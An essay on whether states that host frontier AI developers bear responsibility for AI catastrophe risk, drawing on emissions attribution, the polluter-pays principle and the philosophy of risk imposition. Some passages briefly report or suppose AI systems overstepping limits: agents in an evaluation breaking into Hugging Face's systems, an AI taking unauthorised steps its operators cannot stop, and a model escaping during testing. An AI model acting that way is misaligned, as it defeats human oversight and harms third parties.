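# Responsibility for creating AI catastrophe risk, compared with responsibility for historical carbon emissions

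## Why AI risk is compared with carbon emissions

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, world leaders discussed both climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and some explicitly compared the two. A small group of countries produced most of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, and much of climate politics is about whether those countries have a greater duty than others to deal with the result. Similarly, a few countries, above all the United States and China, host the companies that build the most advanced AI, which prominent researchers think could contribute to a worldwide catastrophe. Do those countries have a special responsibility for that danger, as many people think the big emitters do for warming?

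Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) gives preliminary counts from a spokesperson for the Assembly's president. More than 60% of speakers mentioned AI and nearly three-quarters mentioned climate, so at least roughly a third must have mentioned both. In his farewell address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed climate and AI among "four great tests of power", along with war and inequality, according to Hindustan Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world*. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, reports that Guterres demanded that "polluters must pay" for climate change, but called on the countries leading in AI to share information about safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports that his model for cooperation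 on AI was the arrangements Cold War rivals made to manage nuclear weapons, rather than the climate treaties.

Delegates from poorer countries were more interested in who makes the decisions and who bears the harm. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. He said many of them had treated it as a matter of governance: who gets to design the technology and gain from it, who is exposed to the danger, and who must answer for any harm. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports his remarks, along with a complaint from Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that developing countries risk becoming mere users of technologies designed elsewhere and recipients of other people's rules.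 Much of this concerned growth, jobs and influence, and it can't easily be read as a claim that the United States owes the Congo something for the chance of an AI disaster. But climate negotiators have argued for three decades over the same questions of who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

Donald Trump compared AI risk with climate change in order to dismiss both. He told the UN General Assembly that the people who warn that AI will kill everyone are "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years, and he rejected any global scheme to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). His argument depends on the record of the people giving the warnings, and he got that record wrong. He was referring to a 2018 UN report on when warming would pass 1.5 °C. The report did not predict that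 everyone would die, as Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* points out, and the planet has warmed by about 0.45 °C in the past 12 years, though Trump described it as cooling. Even a failed climate forecast would be weak evidence about AI, because the two sets of warnings rest on different science.

The likeness alone doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion, but it has some basis, because the activity behind each danger is heavily concentrated. In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, a book chapter on justice and global catastrophe, Jones (2023) attributes around 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions from 1751 to 2017 to the United States and around 3% to the whole of Africa. Advanced AI development is even more concentrated. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner who writes as climatexai contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading laboratories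 and "a dozen or two states that matter".

Both dangers also cross borders. Carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it was burned, and an engineered virus or an AI program that copies itself from server to server would not stay in the country it came from. The people in danger have also had little say; nobody in Kinshasa, for example, votes on how a laboratory in California trains its models. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) quotes Guterres telling a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, "An experiment is being run on our own societies". But many of the governments outside the lead want to join the race. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in building the most advanced models, and that every region should develop its own, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger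 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### What the risk consists of

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI contributes to global harm through misuse, loss of human control or conflict. In a case of misuse, a small group might follow a model's instructions to make and release a virus deadlier than any natural one. In a case of lost control, an AI system pursuing a task would take steps that its operators never authorised and cannot stop.

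Loss of control has already happened in a minor form that fell very far short of a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to climatexai, many people read this as a warning shot, and others replied that it was a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off.

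In the definition, "contributes" means that AI need not be the only cause. The group that releases the virus is also a cause, and so perhaps is a government that never funded a system to detect it. "Chance" means that the harm may never happen. A UN scientific report published just before the debate warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to a summary by Boston 25 News.

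The definition leaves out many things people reasonably worry about, including lost jobs, wider inequality and the carbon emissions of data centres. The public seems to worry about these more than about catastrophe. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, cited in climatexai, 64% of respondents named job loss, the most common concern, and 27% named rogue AI, the least common. A country could have a strong complaint about the economic effects of AI and a weak one about catastrophe, or the reverse, so each complaint needs its own argument.

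Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A program that only plays chess is not frontier AI, however well it plays, and a model that led the field two years ago may no longer count. A frontier state is a state where frontier AI is developed, or whose law governs its development. A country that only uses these models is not a frontier state.

### Cause, blame and the duty to repair

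The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about emissions and AI both tend to switch between them. Suppose a woman has her car serviced and drives it carefully, but a hidden defect makes the brakes fail on a hill, and the car goes through a neighbour's fence.

- She is *causally responsible* for the damage. Her driving contributed to it, whether or not she did anything wrong.
- She is not to *blame*. Blame needs a fault of some kind, such as carelessness or a warning that she ignored, and there was none.
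- She may well have *remedial responsibility*, which is a duty to put a bad situation right or to bear the cost of doing so. Somebody has to pay for the fence. If she doesn't, the neighbour does, and he had even less to do with it.

Remedial responsibility can also fall on someone who didn't cause the damage. Her insurer may pay for the whole fence, and a passer-by with a hammer may be the person best placed to prop it up before the dog gets out. Someone can also be to blame without causing any damage. A drunk driver who gets home safely has behaved badly but has nothing to repair.

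These distinctions matter in the climate case because a large share of historical emissions came from people who did not know they were doing harm. Jones cites a classification by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that separates "latent" risks, where many people cause global damage without knowing it, from "commons" risks, where they know and carry on. Burning coal was a latent risk until scientists understood warming, and is now a commons risk. Someone who wants to hold Britain to account for its nineteenth-century factories therefore has to argue that it has a duty to repair the harm because it caused the emissions or benefited from them, not because it was to blame. In the AI case, it would be hard for anyone in the industry to plead ignorance that a risk exists, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, came to the Security Council in September 2026 to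 urge governments to manage the technology.

### What an attribution would be used for

Knowing who contributed to AI catastrophe risk matters because it could support specific demands, and these demands don't all require the same kind of responsibility.

The most direct demand is that frontier states reduce the risk. Guterres's calls to share information, cooperate on testing and build common safeguards are demands of this kind, and they do not depend on who caused the risk. ITWeb describes him as calling on the governments with the greatest AI capabilities to take more responsibility, and a government might have that duty simply because it is the one able to act. For now, the states that create AI risk are largely the same states that are best able to reduce it. This makes the duty easy to assert, but it is hard to tell whether the duty comes from causing the risk or from being able to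 reduce it. The distinction matters once states are asked to pay for more than their own safety measures.

Countries that build no frontier AI may need to defend their hospitals, power grids and disease surveillance against attacks that AI makes easier. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that poorly governed AI could expose critical systems, The Straits Times reports. Should Belize pay for its own defences? In climate policy, campaigners for years treated adaptation (sea walls, drought-resistant crops) as a form of surrender, and it arrived late and underfunded in many of the places that needed it most. climatexai raises the concern that this could happen again with AI. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies must also prepare to absorb the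 harm. Jones adds another grievance from the climate case, that countries with a larger share of historical responsibility stand to earn money by selling clean technology to the countries that will suffer most. The same could easily happen with AI if the companies that build the most capable hacking systems also sell the best protection against them.

The remaining demand comes from countries that safety measures would shut out. If frontier states withheld their strongest models from the rest of the world, or persuaded everyone to slow down, the countries that had gained least from AI so far would lose part of what they expected to gain. The International Monetary Fund said in July 2026 that AI could, under the right circumstances, add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, according to The Straits Times. Climate policy has caused similar harm. Hydroelectric reservoirs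 displaced poor communities in many countries, Jones notes, and the use of food crops for ethanol raised food prices for people who had emitted almost nothing. One might therefore think that frontier states owe compensation or access to the countries they exclude, even if every restriction is justified.

Arguments about responsibility for carbon emissions don't transfer simply to AI, for three reasons. First, AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, whereas the carbon dioxide is already in the air and the warming has begun. Second, AI spreads by release, copying and theft, so other people can create the same risk with their own versions. Third, the leading states and companies claim that their lead makes the world safer because a far more dangerous developer would otherwise be in front.

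### Earlier uses of the comparison

Writers who compare AI with climate change have mostly had aims other than working out who owes what. climatexai advises AI safety advocates to avoid the climate movement's tactical mistakes, such as focusing on a single threshold, relying on fear, and treating China as a permanent obstacle. It suggests that AI may be the more tractable problem because so few parties need to agree, but that restraint is harder to argue for because AI promises so much, whereas nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because fossil fuels powered the industrialisation that made rich countries rich, and poorer countries have resisted limits on emissions for that reason.

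In *Common but Different Futures*, Trisha Ray (2022) of the Observer Research Foundation proposes reviving the treaty principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states must act on climate change but not all equally, and applying it where AI and climate meet. She focuses on the electricity AI uses and the uneven spread of AI's benefits. She observes that AI development and capacity are mostly in the United States, Europe and China, and that countries that stay out of the debate may be bound by terms that a few powerful actors set. She makes no claim about catastrophe, but her worry about countries joining the debate late would apply equally to safety rules.

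Jones writes directly about global catastrophic risk, and argues that scholars of the subject have concentrated on "error and terror", meaning accidents and malice by individuals or small groups. A researcher giving a superintelligent machine the wrong goals would be error, and a cult releasing a virus would be terror. She grants that other scholars have since looked at institutions and systems, but says they still neglect questions of justice. She finds this even in their treatment of climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. That description combines American and African emissions into a single total without distinguishing their shares. Her criticism also applies to AI, where misuse resembles terror and loss of control resembles error. An account of an AI catastrophe that considers only a terrorist and a careless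 engineer leaves out the state that licensed the laboratory, subsidised it or declined to regulate it.

Her main argument for considering justice is practical. She argues that countries that suffer disproportionately will raise the matter in any multilateral negotiation, and that countries that contributed disproportionately will have to respond. In her account, the United States and other rich countries played down these questions and pushed for everyone to cut emissions without offering poorer countries help, which made them less trusted and delayed action on all sides. Governments have not yet taken fixed positions on newer risks, so she sees a chance to get the politics right from the start, and she lists AI among the areas that need research on justice.

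The history is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Jones reports that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets only for industrialised countries, ran into trouble as the emissions of China, Brazil and others grew, and that the Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up the strict division between industrialised and other countries. A critic could say that a rigid split between responsible and non-responsible countries caused as much delay as the refusal to discuss responsibility did. Her argument also shows at most that negotiators would be unwise to ignore claims about responsibility. They might accept such a claim just to get a deal signed, and her chapter leaves open whether a frontier state actually owes anything for the risk it creates.

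## How past emissions are assigned to countries

Jones's figure of around 25% for the American share of past carbon dioxide is close to the share from fossil fuels alone. Evans (2021) put it at about 20% in *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* because he also counted carbon released by clearing forests. Both figures are defensible, and a country's share always depends on choices like this one. But physics limits how much these choices matter, and it is also why we can assign shares at all.

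### Why emissions add up

Plants, soils and oceans absorbed 49% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Winds mix it around the globe, so a tonne from Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne from Gujarat does. Evans notes that the date of the emission also makes little difference. One can therefore simply add up a country's tonnes.

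Warming rises almost in proportion to the total. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, finds this pattern in both observations and climate models, and its central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a country has emitted 400 billion tonnes since 1850. Its contribution to warming is

0.45 °C × (400 ÷ 1,000) = 0.18 °C.

The figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is uncertain. *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (Jones, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The country's likely contribution therefore ranges from 0.11 to 0.25 °C. Its *share* of the warming from carbon dioxide is much less uncertain, because if the climate turns out to be more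 sensitive than scientists thought, every country's contribution grows by the same factor and the shares don't change.

Other gases are harder to include. Jones and colleagues count methane and nitrous oxide, which come partly from cattle, rice fields and fertiliser. They treat a tonne of nitrous oxide as equal to 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but methane needs its own formula because it doesn't last long enough to accumulate in the same way. Including these gases tends to raise the shares of countries with large herds and a lot of rice farming.

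### The choices behind a national share

*World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) gives the latest totals for carbon dioxide, based partly on Jones and colleagues' dataset. People emitted 2,651 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2025. The United States accounts for 542 billion tonnes (just over 20%), China for 336 billion (13%) and Russia for 185 billion (7%). The 27 countries of the European Union together account for 12%. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, American emissions have warmed the planet by about 0.24 °C.

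Scientists revise these totals slightly every year. The 2026 edition of the global carbon budget, an annual stocktake by the research network Global Carbon Project, raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had assumed (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). Revisions of this size hardly affect the ranking of countries, which depends much more on decisions about what to count.

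TheStreet's *The Countries That Have Contributed Most to Global Warming* lists countries' shares of fossil emissions alone, using Our World in Data figures that go back to 1750. The table compares them with the shares Evans calculated for 1850 to 2021, which include land use.

| Country | Fossil emissions only | With land use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.6% | 20.3% |
| China | 13.9% | 11.4% |
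| Russia | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| India | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Brazil | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Indonesia | 0.9% | 4.1% |

Brazil and Indonesia go from minor contributors to fourth and fifth in the world when emissions from land use are included. Land use is hard to justify leaving out because it makes up nearly a third of the cumulative total, but the estimates are less reliable than those for coal and oil. Jones and colleagues average three models that combine records of farmland and forest with assumptions about how fast cleared vegetation decays. For the years before about 1960, the models use data such as population growth to fill gaps in the records.

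Moving the start date from 1850 back to 1750 changes little for fossil fuels, because people burned so little then. Even in 1850, the world's fossil emissions were only about half a percent of today's. The start date could matter more for land use. Several European countries had cleared most of their forests before 1850, so a count starting then leaves out that clearing but includes most of America's.

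The later the count begins, the closer China's total comes to that of the United States, and with a late enough start China's is larger. Half of all emissions since 1850 came in the 40 years before 2021, and China's annual emissions have more than tripled since 2000. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), and CSIRO puts the American figure at 13%. Negotiators for the two countries therefore probably prefer different start dates.

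**Population.** Per current resident, the United States has emitted about 7 times as much as China and 25 times as much as India. Comparing emissions per person seems fairer than comparing totals, since a country with more people can be expected to emit more. But the ranking depends on the choice of population figures. Evans first divided each country's cumulative emissions by its 2021 population, which put Canada first, the United States second and New Zealand thirteenth. When he instead added up each year's emissions per person, New Zealand came first, because it cut down much of its native forest in the nineteenth century, when its population was very small.

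Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual budget, told Evans that people should not read per-person figures as shares of responsibility, because the atmosphere responds to totals. Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, also prefers unadjusted totals, because she thinks readers know that a populous country's total reflects its size but take a per-person figure as a description of how its people behave. Both are right that per-person figures don't measure contributions to warming, but these figures can still matter for what is fair to ask of a country.

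If a factory in Guangdong makes a television for a family in Ohio, the emissions can be assigned to China as the producer or to the United States as the consumer. Assigning emissions to consumers raises the American share by 0.3 percentage points and lowers China's by 1.1, but does not change the order of the top ten countries. These figures may understate the shift, because the necessary trade data only begin in 1990 and so miss earlier trade. In 1890, for example, nearly 20% of Britain's energy use went into goods for export.

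Another method assigns emissions to the country that extracted the fuel. Evans (2026), in *Russia, Saudi Arabia and Australia are largest CO2 exporters of all time*, found that on this basis Australia's contribution more than doubles and Saudi Arabia's more than quadruples. Germany's falls by about 40%, to 54 billion tonnes, according to taz's *Russland, Saudi-Arabien und Australien sind Topklimakiller*. The Saudi government prefers the usual method, and responded that about 1% of historical emissions arose within the country's borders (National Herald, *US, China lead historical emissions*). Robbie Andrew, who compiled the data, told taz that producers and consumers share the responsibility, and that Western powers developed Middle Eastern oil for their own use.

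All these counts assign emissions to the country that occupies the territory today. Carbon Brief's *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* instead assigns emissions under colonial rule to the ruling state, which gives Britain and the Netherlands much larger shares. The United States' share barely changes because the country became independent before nearly all of its emissions took place.

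The United States has the largest cumulative total with or without land use added to fossil fuels, and whether emissions are assigned to the country where goods are consumed, where the emissions occur or where the fuel was extracted. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the United States has contributed more than any other country, but not that it owes a precise share, such as 20%. The difference between 20% and 25% would be worth a lot of money if a treaty divided costs by share.

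### Brazil's attempt to build a treaty on the numbers

Before there was a climate treaty, poorer countries asked for duties based on past emissions. In September 1991, Brazil submitted a draft text under the heading "Differentiated responsibilities - differentiated obligations". It proposed that countries act "in proportion to their historical responsibilities and their capabilities" (United Nations' *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991)).

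The 1992 UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The principle omits the word "historical". The convention's preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past emissions, but does not make this the basis of a debt. When governments adopted a similar principle in the Rio Declaration that year, the United States stated for the record that it accepted a leading role because of its wealth, experience and technical ability, but did not accept any liability. The principle has therefore been ambiguous from the start. Poor countries can read it to mean that rich countries must do more because they caused the problem, while rich countries can read it to mean that they should do more because they are able to.

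In May 1997, during the negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that each country's target should depend on how much its past emissions had raised the temperature. The usual approach was to use emissions in a single year, such as 1990, but Brazil objected that a country's contribution depends on what has built up over time. *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*, a page by the UNFCCC secretariat, describes the method as a simple equation linking accumulated gases to temperature. Under such a rule, a country that industrialised early would have to make deeper cuts than one with the same 1990 emissions but a shorter history of emitting.

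Governments did not adopt the rule, and the industrialised countries negotiated their Kyoto targets instead. Brazil had also wanted industrialised countries that missed their targets to pay into a fund for clean development. At Kyoto this became the Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries count emission cuts they paid for in poorer countries towards their own targets. Qaiyum, in *A Brazilian Proposal*, accuses the industrialised countries of perverting the original idea to suit their needs. It's easy to see her point, since the fund was meant to penalise countries for missing their targets and the mechanism made those targets cheaper to meet.

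A later evaluation found that Brazil's original method was incorrect and overstated industrialised countries' contribution, as edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases* reports. Scientists could fix the method, and they worked on the problem for years. MATCH, an expert group that grew out of Brazil's proposal, estimated the contributions of regions and individual countries, even though nobody was going to use the estimates to set targets. Brazil returned to the idea before the 2013 climate conference in Warsaw and asked for an agreed method of calculating historical responsibility (Bocchini (2013), in *Brazil wants each country’s contribution to global warming calculated*). Two years later the Paris Agreement let every country choose its own target.

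Few global problems can be measured as well as carbon emissions, but good measurements did not lead governments to accept a formula for what each country owed. Measurement alone may not settle responsibility for AI either.

### From emissions to damage

To estimate how much a country has contributed to harm from climate change, researchers have to estimate how the warming it contributed affected people. Several have tried to do this.

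In *National attribution of historical climate damages* (2022), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how each country's emissions had affected incomes in other countries. They used a climate model to simulate the world's temperature with all emissions included, then with one country's emissions left out. The difference is the warming due to that country. They translated it into temperature changes in every other country, and then into lost or gained income, using the historical relationship between temperature and economic growth. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), they did the same for fossil fuel companies and looked at losses from extreme heat. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Saudi oil burned in an American car can therefore appear in both the American account and the oil company's, so adding the two accounts together would count it twice.

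Marshall Burke of Stanford University led a similar, more recent study, summarized in Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*. American emissions since 1990 caused about $10.2 trillion of economic damage worldwide up to 2020, China's caused $8.7 trillion, and the European Union's caused $6.4 trillion. About 30% of the damage from American emissions fell on the United States itself, while India lost about $500 billion and Brazil about $330 billion.

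China comes much closer to the United States here than in the cumulative totals, as one would expect from a count that starts in 1990.

These dollar figures are far less certain than the shares of emissions. Uncertainty about warming per tonne cancels out when comparing countries' shares, but it affects the dollar figures. The link between heat and growth is even less certain. Burke argues that people in a warmer year "grow a little bit less quickly", and that these small losses accumulate over 30 years. If economies instead catch up after a hot year, as some economists think, the damage is much smaller. Even the direction of some effects is in doubt. Callahan and Mankin concluded in 2022 that rich, high-emitting countries had tended to gain from the warming they caused, whereas Burke's team estimates nearly $3 trillion of damage to the United States from its own emissions. All these studies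 also measure income, so they count a village lost to flooding only by the income it earned.

The Stanford study estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 did about $184 of damage by 2020 and will do about $1,840 more by 2100. Roughly nine-tenths of that harm had therefore not happened by 2020. This means that the climate claim, like the AI claim, is partly about future harm. But the warming from carbon already in the air is close to certain, unlike an AI catastrophe.

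In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected several governments' argument that climate change has too many causes for anyone to hold a particular state responsible. It said that scientists can determine each state's contribution to global emissions, past and present. It also said that the ordinary legal test for causation, a sufficiently direct and certain link between a wrongful act and an injury, can be applied to climate change. A claimant would have to show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, and then how far the damage is due to a particular state. The court accepted that the link is looser than in cases of local pollution, but said it is not impossible to prove.

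The opinion is not binding and does not determine how much any state owes. Under the court's reasoning, a state is liable only if it broke a duty, for example by failing to take reasonable measures to limit emissions, including those of private companies. A poor country seeking compensation from another state would therefore have to prove such a breach as well as how much that state emitted.

### The polluter-pays argument

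The polluter-pays principle had a modest beginning. When the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1972, the idea was that factories should pay for their own pollution controls so that prices would reflect the cost of keeping the environment clean. Campaigners and philosophers later applied it to countries and to the past. No treaty sets out the resulting argument in full, but one can reconstruct it like this:

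1. Climate change harms people.
2. Scientists can measure how much each country has contributed to it.
3. A country's contribution remains its own, whatever other countries did.
4. The emissions of companies and people in a country count as the country's.
5. The state knew about the danger, or should have known.
6. It had no adequate justification for letting the emissions happen.
7. Therefore, the country should bear the costs of climate change in proportion to its contribution.

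The evidence for the harm is overwhelming, and the measurements are good for emissions and rough for damage. The third premise is also well supported in the climate case, because each country's emissions add to global warming and don't replace another country's. An American tonne adds warming on top of China's, so the American government would be wrong to say that its emissions hardly matter because China would have warmed the planet anyway.

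The fourth premise, that a government should answer for private emissions in its country, gets less attention than it should. A table of national emissions assumes it, but most of the 542 billion tonnes came from private power stations, factories and cars, so the premise needs a justification. A government might be responsible because it could have regulated these sources, or because the whole country became richer through them. These two justifications won't always make the same countries responsible.

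The fifth and sixth premises are about fault. Ignorance is the best-known defence for early emissions, and another is that the emissions were justified. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguishes subsistence emissions, such as those from a family's cooking fire, from luxury emissions. India can justify far more of its emissions as subsistence than the United States can, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a cooking fire or a private jet.

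Someone could drop both premises and still defend a version of the conclusion, since a duty to repair doesn't require blame. But that version makes every contributor liable, including the family with the cooking fire, and it lacks the accusation of wrongdoing that makes the argument politically powerful.

The rest of the comparison with AI examines these premises one at a time. An argument that works for carbon may fail for AI because any one of them may not hold for AI.

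### Objections about the past

Some critics of the argument think responsibility should not be based on the past at all, regardless of how emissions are measured or who was at fault.

The most common objection is that many of the emitters are dead. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that the case for making the United States pay for past emissions relies on collective guilt. An American born in 2000 neither caused nor could have prevented emissions in 1900, and other taxpayers may have immigrated only recently, but all of them would pay for a climate debt through their taxes.

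One reply to the complaint about collective guilt is that the debt belongs to the state, which still exists. People routinely pay for decisions that their state made before they were born. Britain finished repaying its First World War debts in 2015, and few people thought this meant that the taxpayers of 2015 were to blame for starting the war. I think this is a good reply, because paying for something doesn't imply being to blame for it. But Britain had a contract with its lenders, whereas no British government of 1870 signed an agreement to pay for its coal emissions. The example shows that states can carry old debts, but it doesn't show that past emissions created one.

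Shue (*Global Environment and International Inequality*, 1999) and the economist Eric Neumayer (*In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2000) reply that people in rich countries still benefit from the early emissions, through railways and universities for example, so they can't disclaim the costs. The philosopher Simon Caney (*Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, 2005) points out that this argument replaces the polluter-pays principle instead of defending it. If people must pay because they benefited, it no longer matters whether they or their ancestors polluted. He concludes that the polluter-pays principle can't cover all the costs by itself, and that wealthy people should bear some of them because they are able to.

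The objection also applies to fewer emissions than it seems to. Half of all emissions came after about 1980, so many of the people responsible are alive, and some are still in office. Excluding everything before 1990 would still leave a very large claim, though China's share of it would rise.

The other objection is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the industrial revolution had not happened, people would have met and married differently, and practically nobody alive today would exist. A farmer in Bangladesh therefore can't say that nineteenth-century British factories made her worse off, because without them she would never have been born. This is also a problem for Shue and Neumayer's reply, because a living Briton can equally say that industrialisation did not make him better off.

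Caney considers comparing countries instead of people. Bangladesh would have existed in some form without British coal, and it would have had fewer floods. But he also recognizes that a country doesn't suffer apart from the people in it. A simpler answer is that someone can be wronged without being made worse off overall. For example, a company might bury toxic waste under a town, and the upheaval might lead a couple to meet and have a child. If the waste later makes the child ill, the child still has a complaint against the company. The problem also doesn't arise for recent emissions. If the farmer was born in 1985, carbon dioxide emitted in 2005 can harm her in the ordinary sense.

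Neither objection helps the states that host frontier AI. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the people who built the technology, and most of the officials who allowed it, are still alive and can be held responsible. A catastrophe in the next few decades would mostly harm people who have already been born. It is harder for them to claim compensation now, because they have not yet been harmed, whereas the driver whose brakes failed owed her neighbour for a fence that was actually broken.

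## Blame for a risk before any catastrophe has happened

Because no AI catastrophe has happened, an argument against frontier states has to start from the weaker claim that developing frontier AI exposes people to the risk of one. Philosophers call this risk imposition, and they disagree about whether it gives anyone a complaint if the harm never happens.

### Whether a risk wrongs people if nothing happens

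Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses a case of Russian roulette to test the competing views. A woman walks into her housemate's room at night, points a revolver at her while she sleeps and pulls the trigger. No bullet fires, and the woman never does it again. Suppose the housemate never finds out.

Almost everyone would say that the woman did something seriously wrong. It is harder to say what she did to her housemate, who wakes up in the same state as on any other morning. If the housemate had found out, she might have been terrified or moved out. Bowen sets such effects aside because they come from the discovery, not the risk. Setting them aside also helps with AI, because if fear were the only ground for complaint, a farmer who has never heard of OpenAI would have no claim, even though he faces the same danger as people who have read about it and do have one.

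The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that a risk is itself a harm. People want not to be at risk, and on her account, frustrating that desire makes their lives worse whether or not they notice. If Finkelstein is right, AI development has already harmed nearly everyone alive, which makes the case against frontier states much easier to make.

Bowen doubts that this desire matters in the way Finkelstein needs. In his example, Dan wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, and the snow does him no good. The housemate's desire seems similar, because she wanted to avoid the risk in order to avoid the bullet, and she did avoid it.

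He also argues from arithmetic. Imagine that someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, and each risk counts as harm in proportion to its probability, the first victim has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although they received identical shocks. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims end up at 100. But then the shock added 50 units of harm for the first victim and 75 for the second, and nothing about the shock explains why it would be worse for the second.

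Stephen Perry, another philosopher of law, has a different doubt. People can prefer almost anything, so on Finkelstein's account a risk wouldn't harm someone who didn't mind it. Other critics add that the risk disappears for anyone who knows all the facts, because the chamber under the hammer either holds a bullet or doesn't. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both points. Her theory is meant to depend on what people want, and someone can know everything about the gun beforehand without knowing how the shot will turn out. Bowen still agrees with Perry that a risk of harm isn't a harm.

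John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) explains the wrong of imposing a risk as a loss of freedom. Someone who hides a trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go near it, and with enough traps nobody could plan a life. Bowen asks which option the sleeping housemate lost, and there is no obvious answer. Babies are also a problem for Oberdiek's account, because they don't yet make plans, but playing roulette with a baby is no better than playing it with an adult. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok objects in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, that a person's options are restored once the risk has passed.

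AI risk is more like the field of traps than the revolver, because people can't avoid it. A family worried about a nuclear power station can move to another town, but moving to another country wouldn't protect them from an engineered virus. Even so, Oberdiek's account implies that infants have no complaint about AI risk, which seems as wrong here as it does in the roulette case.

Adriana Placani argues that deliberately putting people at risk without their consent harms their dignity. Bowen replies that playing roulette with someone is disrespectful because there is already a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't create the duty. Placani also limits her account to intentional risks, and it's unclear how that limit would apply to AI companies, which know they are creating a danger but don't intend to create it.

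It seems simpler to say that the woman wronged her housemate without harming her. People have a right that others not gamble with their lives, and she violated it when she pulled the trigger. Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that several plausible accounts support the same verdict on a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian ever seeing her. If this is right, a state could be to blame for AI risk before any catastrophe, but nobody could yet claim compensation from it for losses.

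A right against risk can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive to work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to face risks from others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to travel, whereas the housemate gets nothing from the roulette.

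Whether AI passes Hansson's test depends on whom it endangers. An engineer in California faces the risk but also gets a high salary and the newest tools. A farmer in Bangladesh faces the same risk, has gained much less so far, and couldn't impose a similar risk on Californians. A defender of AI could reply that she stands to gain a great deal in the long run, say from a cheap malaria vaccine that AI helped to design. This reply has some force, but nobody has promised her those benefits. A frontier state that wanted to rely on this argument would have to make sure that she gets the vaccine. Hansson's test therefore supports poorer countries' demands for access to AI as well as for safety.

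### Dangers that pass and dangers that stay

Once the woman puts the revolver away, the danger is over. If she had buried a landmine in the garden instead, she might never think about it again, but the danger would continue, and someone would have to dig it up.

AI companies can create temporary or lasting danger. A company that tests a powerful model on its own computers risks the model escaping during the test. If the model doesn't escape and the company deletes it, the danger from that model is gone. But if the company publishes the model's weights, it can't take back the copies, and the danger lasts as long as people can run them.

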